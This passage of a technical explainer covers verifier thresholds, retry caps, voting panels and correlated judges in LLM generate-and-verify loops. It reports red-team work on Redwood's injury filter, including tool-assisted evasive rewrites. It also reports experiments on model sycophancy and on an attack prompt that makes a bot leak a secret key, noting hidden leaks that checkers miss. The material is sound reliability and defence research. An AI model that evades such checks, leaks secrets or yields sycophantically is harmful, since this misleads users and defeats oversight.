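| Pass rate | 100% | 86.5% | 63.1% |
| Released error share | 10% | 1.16% | 0.095% |
| Average drafts per acceptance | 1 | 1.16 | 1.59 |

The share of released responses that are wrong falls to about a twelfth, but the verifier now rejects 270 correct drafts in every 1,000 instead of 45. For each wrong acceptance the shop avoids, the verifier rejects about 24 more correct drafts.

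Whether that trade is worthwhile depends largely on the number of attempts. With one attempt, 369 customers in 1,000 would get the fallback response, although the generator had written a right answer for 270 of them. With retries, most of those customers would wait longer instead of getting the fallback. Iyengar found this effect in a coding agent that fixes software bugs. With a single attempt, the agent fixed 32.5% of bugs. Requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered that to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good fixes and the agent could not retry. The best plan used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Iyengar counted an abstention as a failure, which would be the wrong measure for a shop that would rather say nothing than mislead a customer.

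A stricter threshold helps only if it raises t/f, which it may not. Iyengar also tested picking the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver, the method for combining weak verifiers. This is close to using the strictest possible threshold. It gave 86–93% accuracy on the maths problems in MATH-500 but only about 43% on the science questions in GPQA, where a single call to a prompted judge reached 46–49%. The top-scoring science answers were apparently no more reliable than those with slightly lower scores.

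A developer also cannot set the threshold by treating the score as a probability, because a score of 0.99 rarely means a 99% chance of being right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine classifiers that detect harmful text and found six of them overconfident. In one test on adversarial text, Llama-Guard's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. The best of three standard corrections still left a gap of 59 points.

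The practical method is to run the verifier on the labelled drafts, work out t and f at every threshold, and choose the loosest threshold that meets the target for released errors. The shop should then measure t and f again on labelled drafts that it did not use for the choice, because some thresholds will look good on the first sample by luck, and the method tends to pick those.

Confirming the stricter setting in the table would take far more than 1,000 drafts, because the verifier so rarely accepts a wrong one. At an f of 0.6%, it would most likely accept none of the 100 wrong drafts in a sample of 1,000. But that result is also compatible with an f of 3%, which would make the released error share 0.47%, about five times the figure in the table.

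### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how strict a threshold could get before output quality fell (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Their system continued stories without letting any character get hurt. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the team measured nearly everything discussed above.

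The system read three sentences of a story and added one more, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. The verifier was a classifier that scored each new sentence for injury. The system kept drawing sentences until one scored below the threshold, up to a cap of 100 attempts. If none did, the fallback response was empty.

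The team trained the classifier, a 304-million-parameter model, on 166,210 story passages that contractors had labelled. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team searched for violent stories until about 10% of the examples contained an injury. If a labeller was unsure, the example counted as injurious, which biased the classifier towards flagging passages.

Ziegler and colleagues then used adversarial training to produce three more classifiers, each time replacing some ordinary examples with ones that had fooled an earlier version. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. The third round added 4,904 passages that contractors had rewritten with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and ranked replacements by how much each would lower it.

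To set the threshold, the team measured how filtering affected the quality of the writing. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered sentences for the same prompt and chose the better one or declared a tie. The team could then test any threshold without new labels by counting how often the sentences that would have passed had won. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The team chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier rejected any sentence it scored as even slightly likely to describe an injury.

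For the final test, the team collected 100,033 new passages without looking for violent ones. Two people labelled each passage and a third settled disagreements. The passages included 2,447 with an injury. The team also compared filtered and unfiltered sentences directly on 5,000 prompts:

| Classifier's training data | Injuries missed | Harmless sentences rejected | Preference for filtered text | Failures per 100,000 outputs, with resampling |
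|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories (baseline) | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 3.0 |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 4.9 |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 3.4 |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2.2 |

The filter threw away about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers hardly noticed, but the retries took extra computation. In use, the classifier rejected 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed. This rate was higher because a violent scene may need dozens of attempts before a sentence passes, while a quiet one usually needs one or two, so violent scenes account for a large part of all proposals.

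The shop should not expect a strict threshold to reduce quality so little. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so losing some of them does little damage, but the question about opened headphones has one right answer, and a strict verifier that scores it badly may reject it every time. Ziegler similarly told Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that a threshold this strict would probably reduce quality more on tasks with less freedom.

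### Estimating the failure rate with resampling

The baseline's raw miss rate was 2 in 2,447 injurious sentences, or about 82 in 100,000, but its estimated failure rate in use was only 3 in 100,000. The rates differ mostly because the miss rate is a share of injurious sentences, while a reader sees accepted sentences, nearly all of which were harmless to begin with. The baseline accepted about 72,700 of the test sentences, including the two it missed, so about 2.8 in 100,000 accepted sentences were injurious.

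That figure still isn't quite right for a system that retries. Ziegler told Filan that this is because some prompts lead to injuries far more often than others. Suppose the classifier accepts only one sentence in 20 after a violent prompt. In a test with one sentence per prompt, the classifier will usually reject the sentence, and the prompt will drop out of the calculation. In use, the system retries until a sentence passes, which takes about 20 attempts and gives the classifier about 20 chances to make a mistake.

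The team corrected for this by weighting. For each test sentence that the classifier accepted, the generator wrote 100 other sentences for the same prompt, and the classifier scored them. If it accepted a fraction a of these, the test sentence got a weight of 1/a:

failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious sentences / total weight of all accepted sentences

A prompt with an acceptance rate of one in 20 therefore counts 20 times, to make up for the 19 times in 20 that it would have dropped out. The extra sentences need no human labels because the calculation uses only the classifier's verdicts on them.

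The correction here was small, from 2.8 to 3.0, but it can be large. Suppose 90% of the shop's questions are easy, with 98% of drafts right, and 10% are hard, with 18% right. Overall, 90% of drafts are still right, and with one attempt the released error share is still 1.16%. Answers to hard questions make up only 3% of those released, because the verifier rejects most drafts for them. If the shop retried until every question had an accepted answer, that share would rise to 10% and the released error share to 3.4%, even though the accuracy of accepted answers to each kind of question would be unchanged.

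Redwood's estimate was also very uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 7 in 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that was probably too narrow, since a few unseen failures on heavily weighted prompts could make the true rate much higher. One of the baseline's two misses was debatable. It was a remark about remembering a "past life", which implies that someone once died.

### Attacks on the filter and the team's later judgement

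The low failure rate on ordinary stories did not show how well the filter would resist deliberate attack, so the team paid contractors to find injurious passages that the classifiers would accept, and timed them. With the rewriting tool, each success took an average of 13 minutes against the baseline and 26 minutes against the classifier with all the adversarial training. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, but they still succeeded. It had no measurable effect on the failure rate on ordinary stories, where the four classifiers differed by a single miss.

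Most of the contractors' successes were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. But a member of the team later needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies immediately. The final classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) said that the team's first blog post about the work was too positive in tone and gave a misleading impression of how much the team had achieved. The team had originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling alone was enough to find failures. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain against attacks came from the classifier learning to spot the odd style of tool-written passages. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the final classifier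 passed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, so any protection it gave against them depended on the extremely strict threshold.

The post did not treat the result as evidence that adversarial training fails, because the team could have run it better. The team had rewarded contractors for getting the lowest scores, which led them to write ambiguous passages. It had also updated the classifier only once while the contractors used the tool, so they could repeat the same tricks. In the interview, Ziegler added that the definition of injury had been too broad, and that it would have been better to define the real failure narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider class of text around it. For the shop, the real failure might be an answer that costs a customer money, such as a false promise of a refund. The verifier could then learn to reject any unclear statement about refunds, and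 staff would count the false promises separately when they measure f.

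## Using several checks on each response

A developer can let fewer wrong answers through by tightening the threshold, or by checking each draft several times and combining the verdicts. A prompted language model may judge the same draft differently on different calls, so a second check can catch an error the first missed.

### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

Watts and Sokol (2024) proposed a simple way to do this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, and later named it Repeated Checking with Regeneration. The generator writes a draft, and n identical checkers vote on it independently. If at least k of them approve, the system releases the draft. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again, with no cap on the number of retries.

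As before, t and f are the chances that one check accepts a right draft and a wrong draft. If the votes are independent, the chances T and F that the whole panel accepts a right draft and a wrong draft are:

T = Σ C(n, i) × tⁱ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

F = Σ C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. If the shop requires two approvals out of three, its f of 10% gives F = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

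T and F then replace t and f in the earlier formulas for the pass rate and the released error share.

If one check costs c times as much as one draft, each attempt costs 1 + nc. Dividing by the pass rate gives the average cost of a released answer, measured in drafts:

cost per released answer = (1 + nc) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol calculate the error share and the cost for many pairs. They discard every pair that another pair beats on both, then take the cheapest one that meets the target. Here are some options for the shop, supposing that a check costs a fifth as much as a draft:

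| Approvals needed | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Released error share | Cost per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 1.16% | 1.39 |
| 2 of 2 | 90.3% | 1.0% | 0.12% | 1.72 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 0.31% | 1.79 |
| 3 of 4 | 98.6% | 0.37% | 0.04% | 2.03 |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.07 |

For a target of 0.2%, the shop should require two approvals out of two. Requiring two out of three costs more and releases more errors. For a target of 0.1%, requiring three out of four costs the least.

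However, the cost formula leaves out the fallback response. With a cap of one attempt, the two-out-of-two rule would send 19% of customers to the fallback, compared with 10% for the two-out-of-three rule. A shop with a low cap might therefore prefer two out of three.

The shop can save some money by running the checks one after another and stopping once the result is certain, but customers wait longer. Under the two-out-of-two rule, the shop needs the second check only for the 86.5% of drafts that pass the first.

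### Two experiments with six checkers

Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks in the workshop version they published in September 2026. The first was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem whose answer is 7, and a scripted user then insisted that the answer was 5. The model's final answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway them.

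In the second task, a GPT-3.5 model acted as a customer service bot with access to a secret employee key. One attack prompt got it to reveal something about the key 11 times out of 50. The checkers received both the attack and the reply.

Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on each of these 150 drafts and made two predictions for each task. The simpler one puts the average approval rates into the formulas above. The other gives each sampled draft its own approval rate and calculates the chance P that the panel would accept it:

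released error share = (sum of P over the wrong drafts) / (sum of P over all drafts)

This second prediction is higher, because some wrong drafts fool the checkers much more often than others and are more likely to get through. The team then ran the system with six checkers until it had released 1,000 answers on each task:

| | Sycophancy | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without checks | 62% | 22% |
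| Right drafts that one check accepts | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Wrong drafts that one check accepts | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Cost of a check, in drafts | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Prediction from average rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Prediction from individual drafts | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong answers among those released | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Cost per released answer, in drafts | 6.61 | about 10.8 |

The workshop version describes the rule as k = 4 approvals out of six, but the results fit a rule of three approvals. In the 2024 version, k counted disapprovals, so four disapprovals rejected a draft and three approvals were enough to pass it. The binomial formula reproduces the predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% with three approvals, but gives 3.7% and 0.35% with four. A developer who used the printed setting would get a stricter system than the one in the experiment and would need about 8.8 drafts per answer on the sycophancy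 task instead of 6.6.

Both sycophancy predictions were close to the result. The password result also looks close to its predictions, but partly by luck. The bot leaked the key in 168 of 1,137 drafts, or 15%, instead of the expected 22%. The panel accepted 19% of those leaks, compared with the 8% predicted from the average rates. If the bot had leaked the key in 22% of drafts, about 5% of released answers would have been unsafe.

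### The projection of one failure in a trillion

Watts and Sokol also estimate the cost of reducing failures to one in a trillion. Using average rates, they get 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the sycophancy task and 41 times on the password task. Using individual drafts, they get 109 and 160 times.

They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. With enough voters and a high enough k, the panel rejects nearly everything except that output, so if it is unsafe, the system releases it almost every time.

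The condition held in both samples, but each sample contained only 50 or 100 drafts written for a single prompt. If one draft in 1,000 leaked the key in a way no checker detects, such as in the first letters of a poem, a sample of 50 would contain no such leak 95% of the time. These leaks would make up at least 0.13% of released answers however many checkers voted, over a billion times the projected rate.

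The condition is more plausible for the sycophancy task, where the checkers receive only a final number and few different numbers come up. A customer service reply can take countless forms, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition there. The lowest failure rate they measured was 3.2%. The experiments support using the method for reductions such as 62% to 16%, but they provide almost no evidence about failure rates as low as one in a trillion.

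### When extra votes let more errors through

Taking a majority vote over several checks makes the verdict on a given draft more consistent. If the checker accepts a wrong draft more than half the time, a majority vote will accept it even more often. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that majority voting over independent checks makes verdicts more reliable but does not change whether an item is more likely to be accepted or rejected.

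Suppose the shop's verifier always accepts 19 out of 20 right drafts and never accepts the twentieth, so voting cannot change T. The effect of extra votes then depends on how the wrong acceptances are spread:

| Wrong drafts | Released error share with one check | With a majority of three | With very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one fools 10% of checks | 1.16% | 0.33% | 0% |
| One in eight fools 80% of checks, and the rest fool none | 1.16% | 1.29% | 1.44% |

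The average f is 10% in both rows, so a test with one check per draft could not tell them apart.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the acceptance rates with one check, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k checks. The extra checks make accepted answers less accurate if

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting lowers the accuracy of accepted answers only if it increases acceptances of wrong drafts by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones, so it can improve accuracy even when it accepts more wrong drafts. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of drafts are right, and one check accepts 60% of right drafts and 47% of wrong ones. With very many votes, these rates rise to 100% and 60%, and the accuracy of accepted answers rises from 46.0% to 52.6%. If the acceptance rate for right drafts were instead 90% with one check or many, accuracy would fall from 56.1% to 50.0%.

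Iyengar found something close to each case in real data, using answers from a Llama model and assigning each check at random to one of eight prompted judges. On the maths problems in MATH-500, replacing one check with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, a third of which had fooled at least six of the eight judges. Nine checks lowered the accuracy of accepted answers on 61% of the problems, but the average over all problems hardly changed, so the main loss was the compute used for eight useless checks.

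On the science questions in GPQA, nine checks cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and increased right ones by 7%, which raised the average accuracy of accepted answers from 56.9% to 63.8%. Voting did not improve the same judges' results on another set of questions.

Requiring every check to approve avoids the problem with majorities, since an extra check can never increase wrong acceptances. But the extra checks may catch far fewer wrong drafts than expected. Aksu shows that if checks are independent, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the target error rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows that when they are not independent, the wrong drafts that survive the first few checks are mostly ones the checker often accepts, so each further check catches a smaller share of them.

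In Han's main example, half of all drafts are right, every right draft passes, and one check accepts 30% of wrong drafts. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong draft is 0.3. Assuming independence, five checks would leave 0.24% of released answers wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%. Ten checks would leave 1.8%, about 3,000 times what independence predicts. These figures come from a mathematical model that Han has tested only on synthetic data, but the shop can measure the correlation itself by running its verifier twice on each wrong draft:

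correlation = (share accepted both times − f²) / (f × (1 − f))

Suppose the shop's verifier accepts 10 of 100 wrong drafts on a typical run. If two runs were independent, both would accept about one of the 100. If both accept seven instead, the correlation between runs is 0.67, and the two-out-of-two rule would leave over 0.8% of released answers wrong instead of 0.12%. Adding a different kind of check would help more than running the same one a third time.

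### Panels of different judges

One way to get more independent votes is to use different models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence this adds, using nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to checking whether a policy supports a claim. The usual formula for the number of effective votes is

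effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With r at 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of their quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

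These figures may overstate how often the judges share real mistakes, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. On such items, judges who all choose the less popular reading count as making the same error. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

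Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model chose the better response 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models averaged only 63% accuracy on the same pairs, but were equivalent to 3.75 independent ones. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could explain part of the difference, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

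Strong models shared few errors with weak ones. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model panel did better, at 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. A developer should therefore compare panels by their error rates on labelled drafts, and use the number of effective votes to avoid trusting agreement too much.

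### Limiting one kind of error

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check each step of a chain of reasoning. It sets a limit on wrong acceptances and then tries to reduce wrong rejections, because a wrong step that passes can spoil everything after it, while after a wrong rejection the generator can try again. With a limit of zero, the verifier has to reject every step it is unsure about. Balcan and colleagues prove that allowing one more wrong acceptance can sometimes prevent arbitrarily many wrong rejections, so a limit of zero may greatly increase wrong rejections.

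The method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks a whole mathematical proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error.

Rejecting correct drafts can also reduce accuracy, because the retry may produce a wrong draft that passes. In another of Han's examples, most correct drafts sometimes fail a check, while a few wrong drafts pass almost every time. Requiring approval from more checks raises the accuracy of released answers to 78.7% at five checks, then lowers it to 62.3% at twenty.

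When right answers are rare, it can make more sense to limit wrong rejections. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider mathematicians who read every AI-written proof that passes the verifier. The researchers cap the share of valid proofs that the verifier may reject, and try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible. They find that sampling more verdicts on whole proofs soon stops helping.

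Their system, OSVerify, first has a model search the whole proof and smaller parts of it for possible errors. It then uses a second prompt to check separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. One confirmed error is enough to reject the proof. For the shop, a suspected error might be "the draft says 30 days, but the policy says 14 for opened items", which is easier to judge than the reply as a whole.

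On problems from the Putnam competition, when each method could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs, voting on whole proofs rejected 38% of invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 70%. If one proof in 20 were valid, a mathematician would have to read about 13 proofs to find a valid one after voting, and about seven after OSVerify. Across the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs people had to read by 46% on average, and by 57% with a specially trained second step. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure performance.

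*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) uses two thresholds to limit both kinds of error. The system accepts drafts that score above the upper threshold, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a more expensive and reliable check, which in the shop could be a member of staff. It also sends a random sample of the other drafts to that check, to find out whether the thresholds are still right.

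Suppose the system may accept at most 1% of wrong drafts. Each time a reliable check finds that a draft is wrong, the upper threshold rises by 99 small steps if the draft scored above it and falls by one step if the draft scored below it. The system gives more weight to results from the random samples to make up for the clear cases that nobody checked. The rises and falls balance when the system accepts one wrong draft in 100.

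Such a limit applies to f, so the share of errors among released responses still depends on how often the generator is right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead sets a statistical limit on the share of errors among the judge verdicts that the system accepts. The system sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation instead of abstaining on all of them, so it can keep more verdicts.

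## Setting the retry cap from a target reliability

A shop that wants its assistant to be "99.9% reliable" might mean that at most one customer in 1,000 gets the fallback response, or that at most one in 1,000 gets a wrong answer. Raising the attempt cap reduces the number of customers who get the fallback response but slightly increases the number who get a wrong answer.

### From a permitted fallback rate to a cap

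A customer gets the fallback response only if the verifier rejects every draft. The verifier rejects one draft with probability 1 − s, where s is the pass rate. If the attempts are independent, which real ones often are not, the chance that it rejects N in a row is

fallback rate = (1 − s)ᴺ

Let e be the highest fallback rate the shop will allow. Taking logarithms gives the cap:

N ≥ ln(e) / ln(1 − s)

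The shop rounds the result up to a whole number. For a fallback rate of at most 0.1%, the result at the original threshold, where the pass rate is 86.5%, is 6.91 / 2.00 = 3.45, so four attempts are enough. At the stricter threshold, where the pass rate is 63.1%, the result is 6.94, so the shop needs seven. Each extra attempt divides the fallback rate by 7.4 at the original threshold but only by 2.7 at the stricter one.

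The shop can measure s without labelling anything, because s is the share of first drafts that the verifier accepts. With 1,000 drafts, the estimate is accurate to within two or three percentage points. That margin doesn't change the cap of four, but at the stricter threshold a slightly lower pass rate would raise the cap from seven attempts to eight.

Most requests use far fewer attempts than the cap allows. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − s, the third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. Adding these up gives

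average attempts = (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) / s

The expected number of drafts per customer is 1.16 with a cap of four at the original threshold and 1.58 with a cap of seven at the stricter one. Raising the cap from four to ten at the original threshold would add less than one draft per 2,000 customers.

The stronger reason for a low cap is waiting time. If a draft and its check together take three seconds, a customer whose drafts all fail under a cap of seven waits 21 seconds and then gets the fallback response. A shop that limits the wait to 12 seconds can make only four attempts, and at the stricter threshold 1.9% of its customers would get the fallback.

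### The ceiling on right answers

Let a be the chance that a draft is right and the verifier accepts it, which is 85.5% for the shop. The loop releases a right answer on the third attempt, for example, if the verifier rejects two drafts and then accepts a right one, which has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up all N attempts gives

right answers released = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar derives the same formula. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one draft passes, and a/s is the chance that a passing draft is right. Only the factor in brackets depends on N, and it approaches 1 as N grows, so the share of customers who get a right answer approaches a/s but never exceeds it.

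At the original threshold, the shop's results are:

| Attempt cap | Right answer | Wrong answer | Fallback response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.50% | 1.00% | 13.50% |
| 2 | 97.04% | 1.13% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 98.60% | 1.15% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 98.81% | 1.16% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 98.84% | 1.16% | 0% |

Allowing four attempts instead of one is clearly worthwhile here. Out of 1,000 customers, about 133 who would otherwise have received the fallback get a right answer, and one or two get a wrong answer.

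If the shop wants at most 0.1% of customers to get a wrong answer, it has to change the verifier or the generator. Changing the cap isn't enough, because even with a single attempt 1.0% of customers get a wrong answer. The stricter threshold with a cap of seven would narrowly meet both versions of the 99.9% target, with wrong answers at 0.095% and fallbacks at 0.094%, but it would raise the average from 1.16 drafts per customer to 1.58.

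A shop might instead set a target R for the share of customers who get a right answer. Solving the formula for N gives

N ≥ ln(1 − R × s/a) / ln(1 − s)

A retry cap can meet the target reliability R only if R is below a/s. At the original threshold, a/s is 98.84%, so no cap can reach a target of 99%. At the stricter threshold, a/s is 99.90%, and five attempts are enough.

The ceiling also makes it risky to extrapolate from a small trial. Iyengar took 32 samples for each of a set of maths and programming problems, simulated a fallible verifier, and predicted the success rate for up to 8,192 samples. A power law, which kept predicting improvement, was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a method based on the formula. The gap was much smaller with real tests as the verifier, on the programming problems in CodeContests, where the power law was off by 2.8 points and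 the formula-based method by 2.1.

Once a draft has passed, further drafts only cost money. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no change in success. The saving was small because the models never solve most of those problems, so the loop often used the whole budget. By stopping at the first accepted draft, the shop would save about 71% compared with always drawing four.

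### Tasks with many dependent steps

An error rate of 1.16% may be tolerable for single questions but not for a long task in which each step builds on the last. Suppose the shop has an agent that corrects its stock records in 100 steps, each using the balance from the one before. Every step has its own retry loop, with the original threshold and a cap of four. If a step uses up its attempts, the whole task stops.

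Each step has a 98.81% chance of producing a correct result, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.9881¹⁰⁰, or about 30%. If the pass rate stays the same after an error, about 3% of runs stop early because a step has run out of attempts. The remaining 67% look complete but contain at least one wrong step. Removing the cap would raise the share of fully correct runs only to 31%, while using the stricter threshold with seven attempts would raise it to 83%.

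This calculation needs the error rate of a step when all earlier steps are correct. An average over all steps can be too high, because one error often leads to others. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses reasoning traces in which a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. The chance of a run with no errors depends only on the 3.1% rate.

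*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that multiplying average step accuracies can underestimate or overestimate how many runs succeed. The estimate is too low if errors cluster in the same hard cases. For example, if all of the shop's errors fell on a tenth of its tasks, the other nine-tenths would have no errors, even with the same average error per step. The estimate is too high if handing work from one agent to another introduces new errors.

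The shop could instead check only the finished task and start again if it is wrong, but this would throw away a lot of correct work. If each step's draft is right 90% of the time, only one run in about 38,000 would get all 100 steps right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with two subproblems, each of which a model solves half the time. If the model does two complete runs, there is a 44% chance that at least one solves both subproblems. If it tries each subproblem twice separately, the chance of solving both rises to 56%, because the right answers can come from different runs.

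### When a finite cap is enough for a long task

Keeping intermediate results is safe only if they are usually right. Liu and colleagues work out how accurate they must be. Let m be the number of steps. Suppose that whenever the work so far is right, a draft of the next step passes with probability at least s, and a draft that passes is wrong with probability at most q. Then

chance that every step is right ≥ [(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) × (1 − q)]ᵐ

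The attempts at a single step must be independent, with the same chances each time. The steps themselves can depend on one another, because the limits on s and q apply after any correct history.

A higher cap brings the first factor closer to 1 but leaves 1 − q as it was. If d is the highest permitted chance of failure, a finite cap can therefore guarantee the target only if

q < 1 − (1 − d)^(1/m)

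For small d, this is roughly d/m. If the shop wants 90% of its 100-step runs to be flawless, q must be below 0.105%. The original threshold gives a q of 1.16%, which is eleven times too high. The stricter threshold gives 0.095%, which just qualifies, and needs ten attempts per step. On a 111-step task, it would miss the 90% target however many attempts the shop allowed.

The required retry cap grows slowly with the length of the task. If the verifier accepts half of all drafts, doubling the number of steps raises the cap by only about one attempt per step. But the share of released outputs that are wrong must also halve, which is usually much harder than allowing another attempt.

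This worst-case guarantee assumes that no later step can undo an accepted error, so a system that repairs its earlier mistakes may succeed with a less accurate verifier.

Liu and colleagues also show that a task can use far fewer attempts than the cap allows. In their example, a task has 100 steps and a cap of 12 attempts per step, so it could use up to 1,200 attempts. If the verifier rejects half of all drafts and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, the task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

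After a wrong acceptance, the agent may reach a state in which almost nothing passes. A step from such a state wastes attempts, but it is also likely to reach the retry cap and end the run, so a run is unlikely to go through many of these steps. Liu and colleagues use this to bound the average work even when the rejection rates after an error are unknown.

The limit depends on the rules of the loop. If the agent continues with a fallback result after a failed step, it could use all N attempts at every step. The same can happen if rejected drafts change how later ones are written, for example if the verifier always rejects the first N − 1 attempts and accepts the last. A developer who adds either feature should budget for N attempts at every step. Liu and colleagues' experiments used a different procedure, so they don't test these guarantees.

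### What a verified chain costs

To compare verifiers for a long task, a developer needs the cost as well as the error rate. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate both for a loop that retries each step until a draft passes. The average cost is the cost per released answer multiplied by the number of steps. With c again as the cost of a check relative to a draft,

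average cost = m × (1 + c) / s

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

This assumes that s and q are the same at every step. For the shop's 100-step task, with a check costing a fifth as much as a draft, the results are:

| Verifier | Average cost, in drafts | Runs with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | more than 99.99% |
| Original threshold | 139 | 69% |
| Two independent approvals at the original threshold | 172 | 12% |
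| Stricter threshold | 190 | 9% |
| Perfect verifier | 133 | 0% |

A perfect verifier would be cheaper than any of the imperfect ones because it would never reject a correct draft. An exact check, where one exists, can therefore save money as well as prevent errors.

If drafts are usually right and checks are expensive, it can be cheaper to check several steps together. Zhao and colleagues consider a system that checks every j steps and, if it finds an error, goes back to the last point that passed. With a perfect check and a chance ε of an error at each step,

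average cost = (m/j) × (j + c) / (1 − ε)ʲ

A longer interval means fewer checks, but more work to repeat after an error. When both ε and c × ε are small, the interval that takes the least total work is close to √(c/ε). If 1% of steps are wrong and a check takes a fifth as much work as a draft, this is about 4.5 steps. A 100-step task would take as much work as 109 drafts with a check every four steps, compared with 121 with a check after every step. At the shop's 10% error rate, checking every step takes the least work. The same is true if the work of a check grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers.

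Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step chains of arithmetic. From a measured error rate of 4.9% per step, they predicted that 44.8% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. They then counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 drafts. Of the intervals tested, those with the lowest totals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. In another test, checking every four steps used the equivalent of 25.2 drafts per chain, exactly as predicted, and one chain in 100 failed. The check was a program that calculated the right result, so these tests support the formula for the total number of drafts but don't show how a fallible verifier would perform.

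A second experiment used a model as the verifier. GPT-6 Astra solved 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem used the answer to an earlier one:

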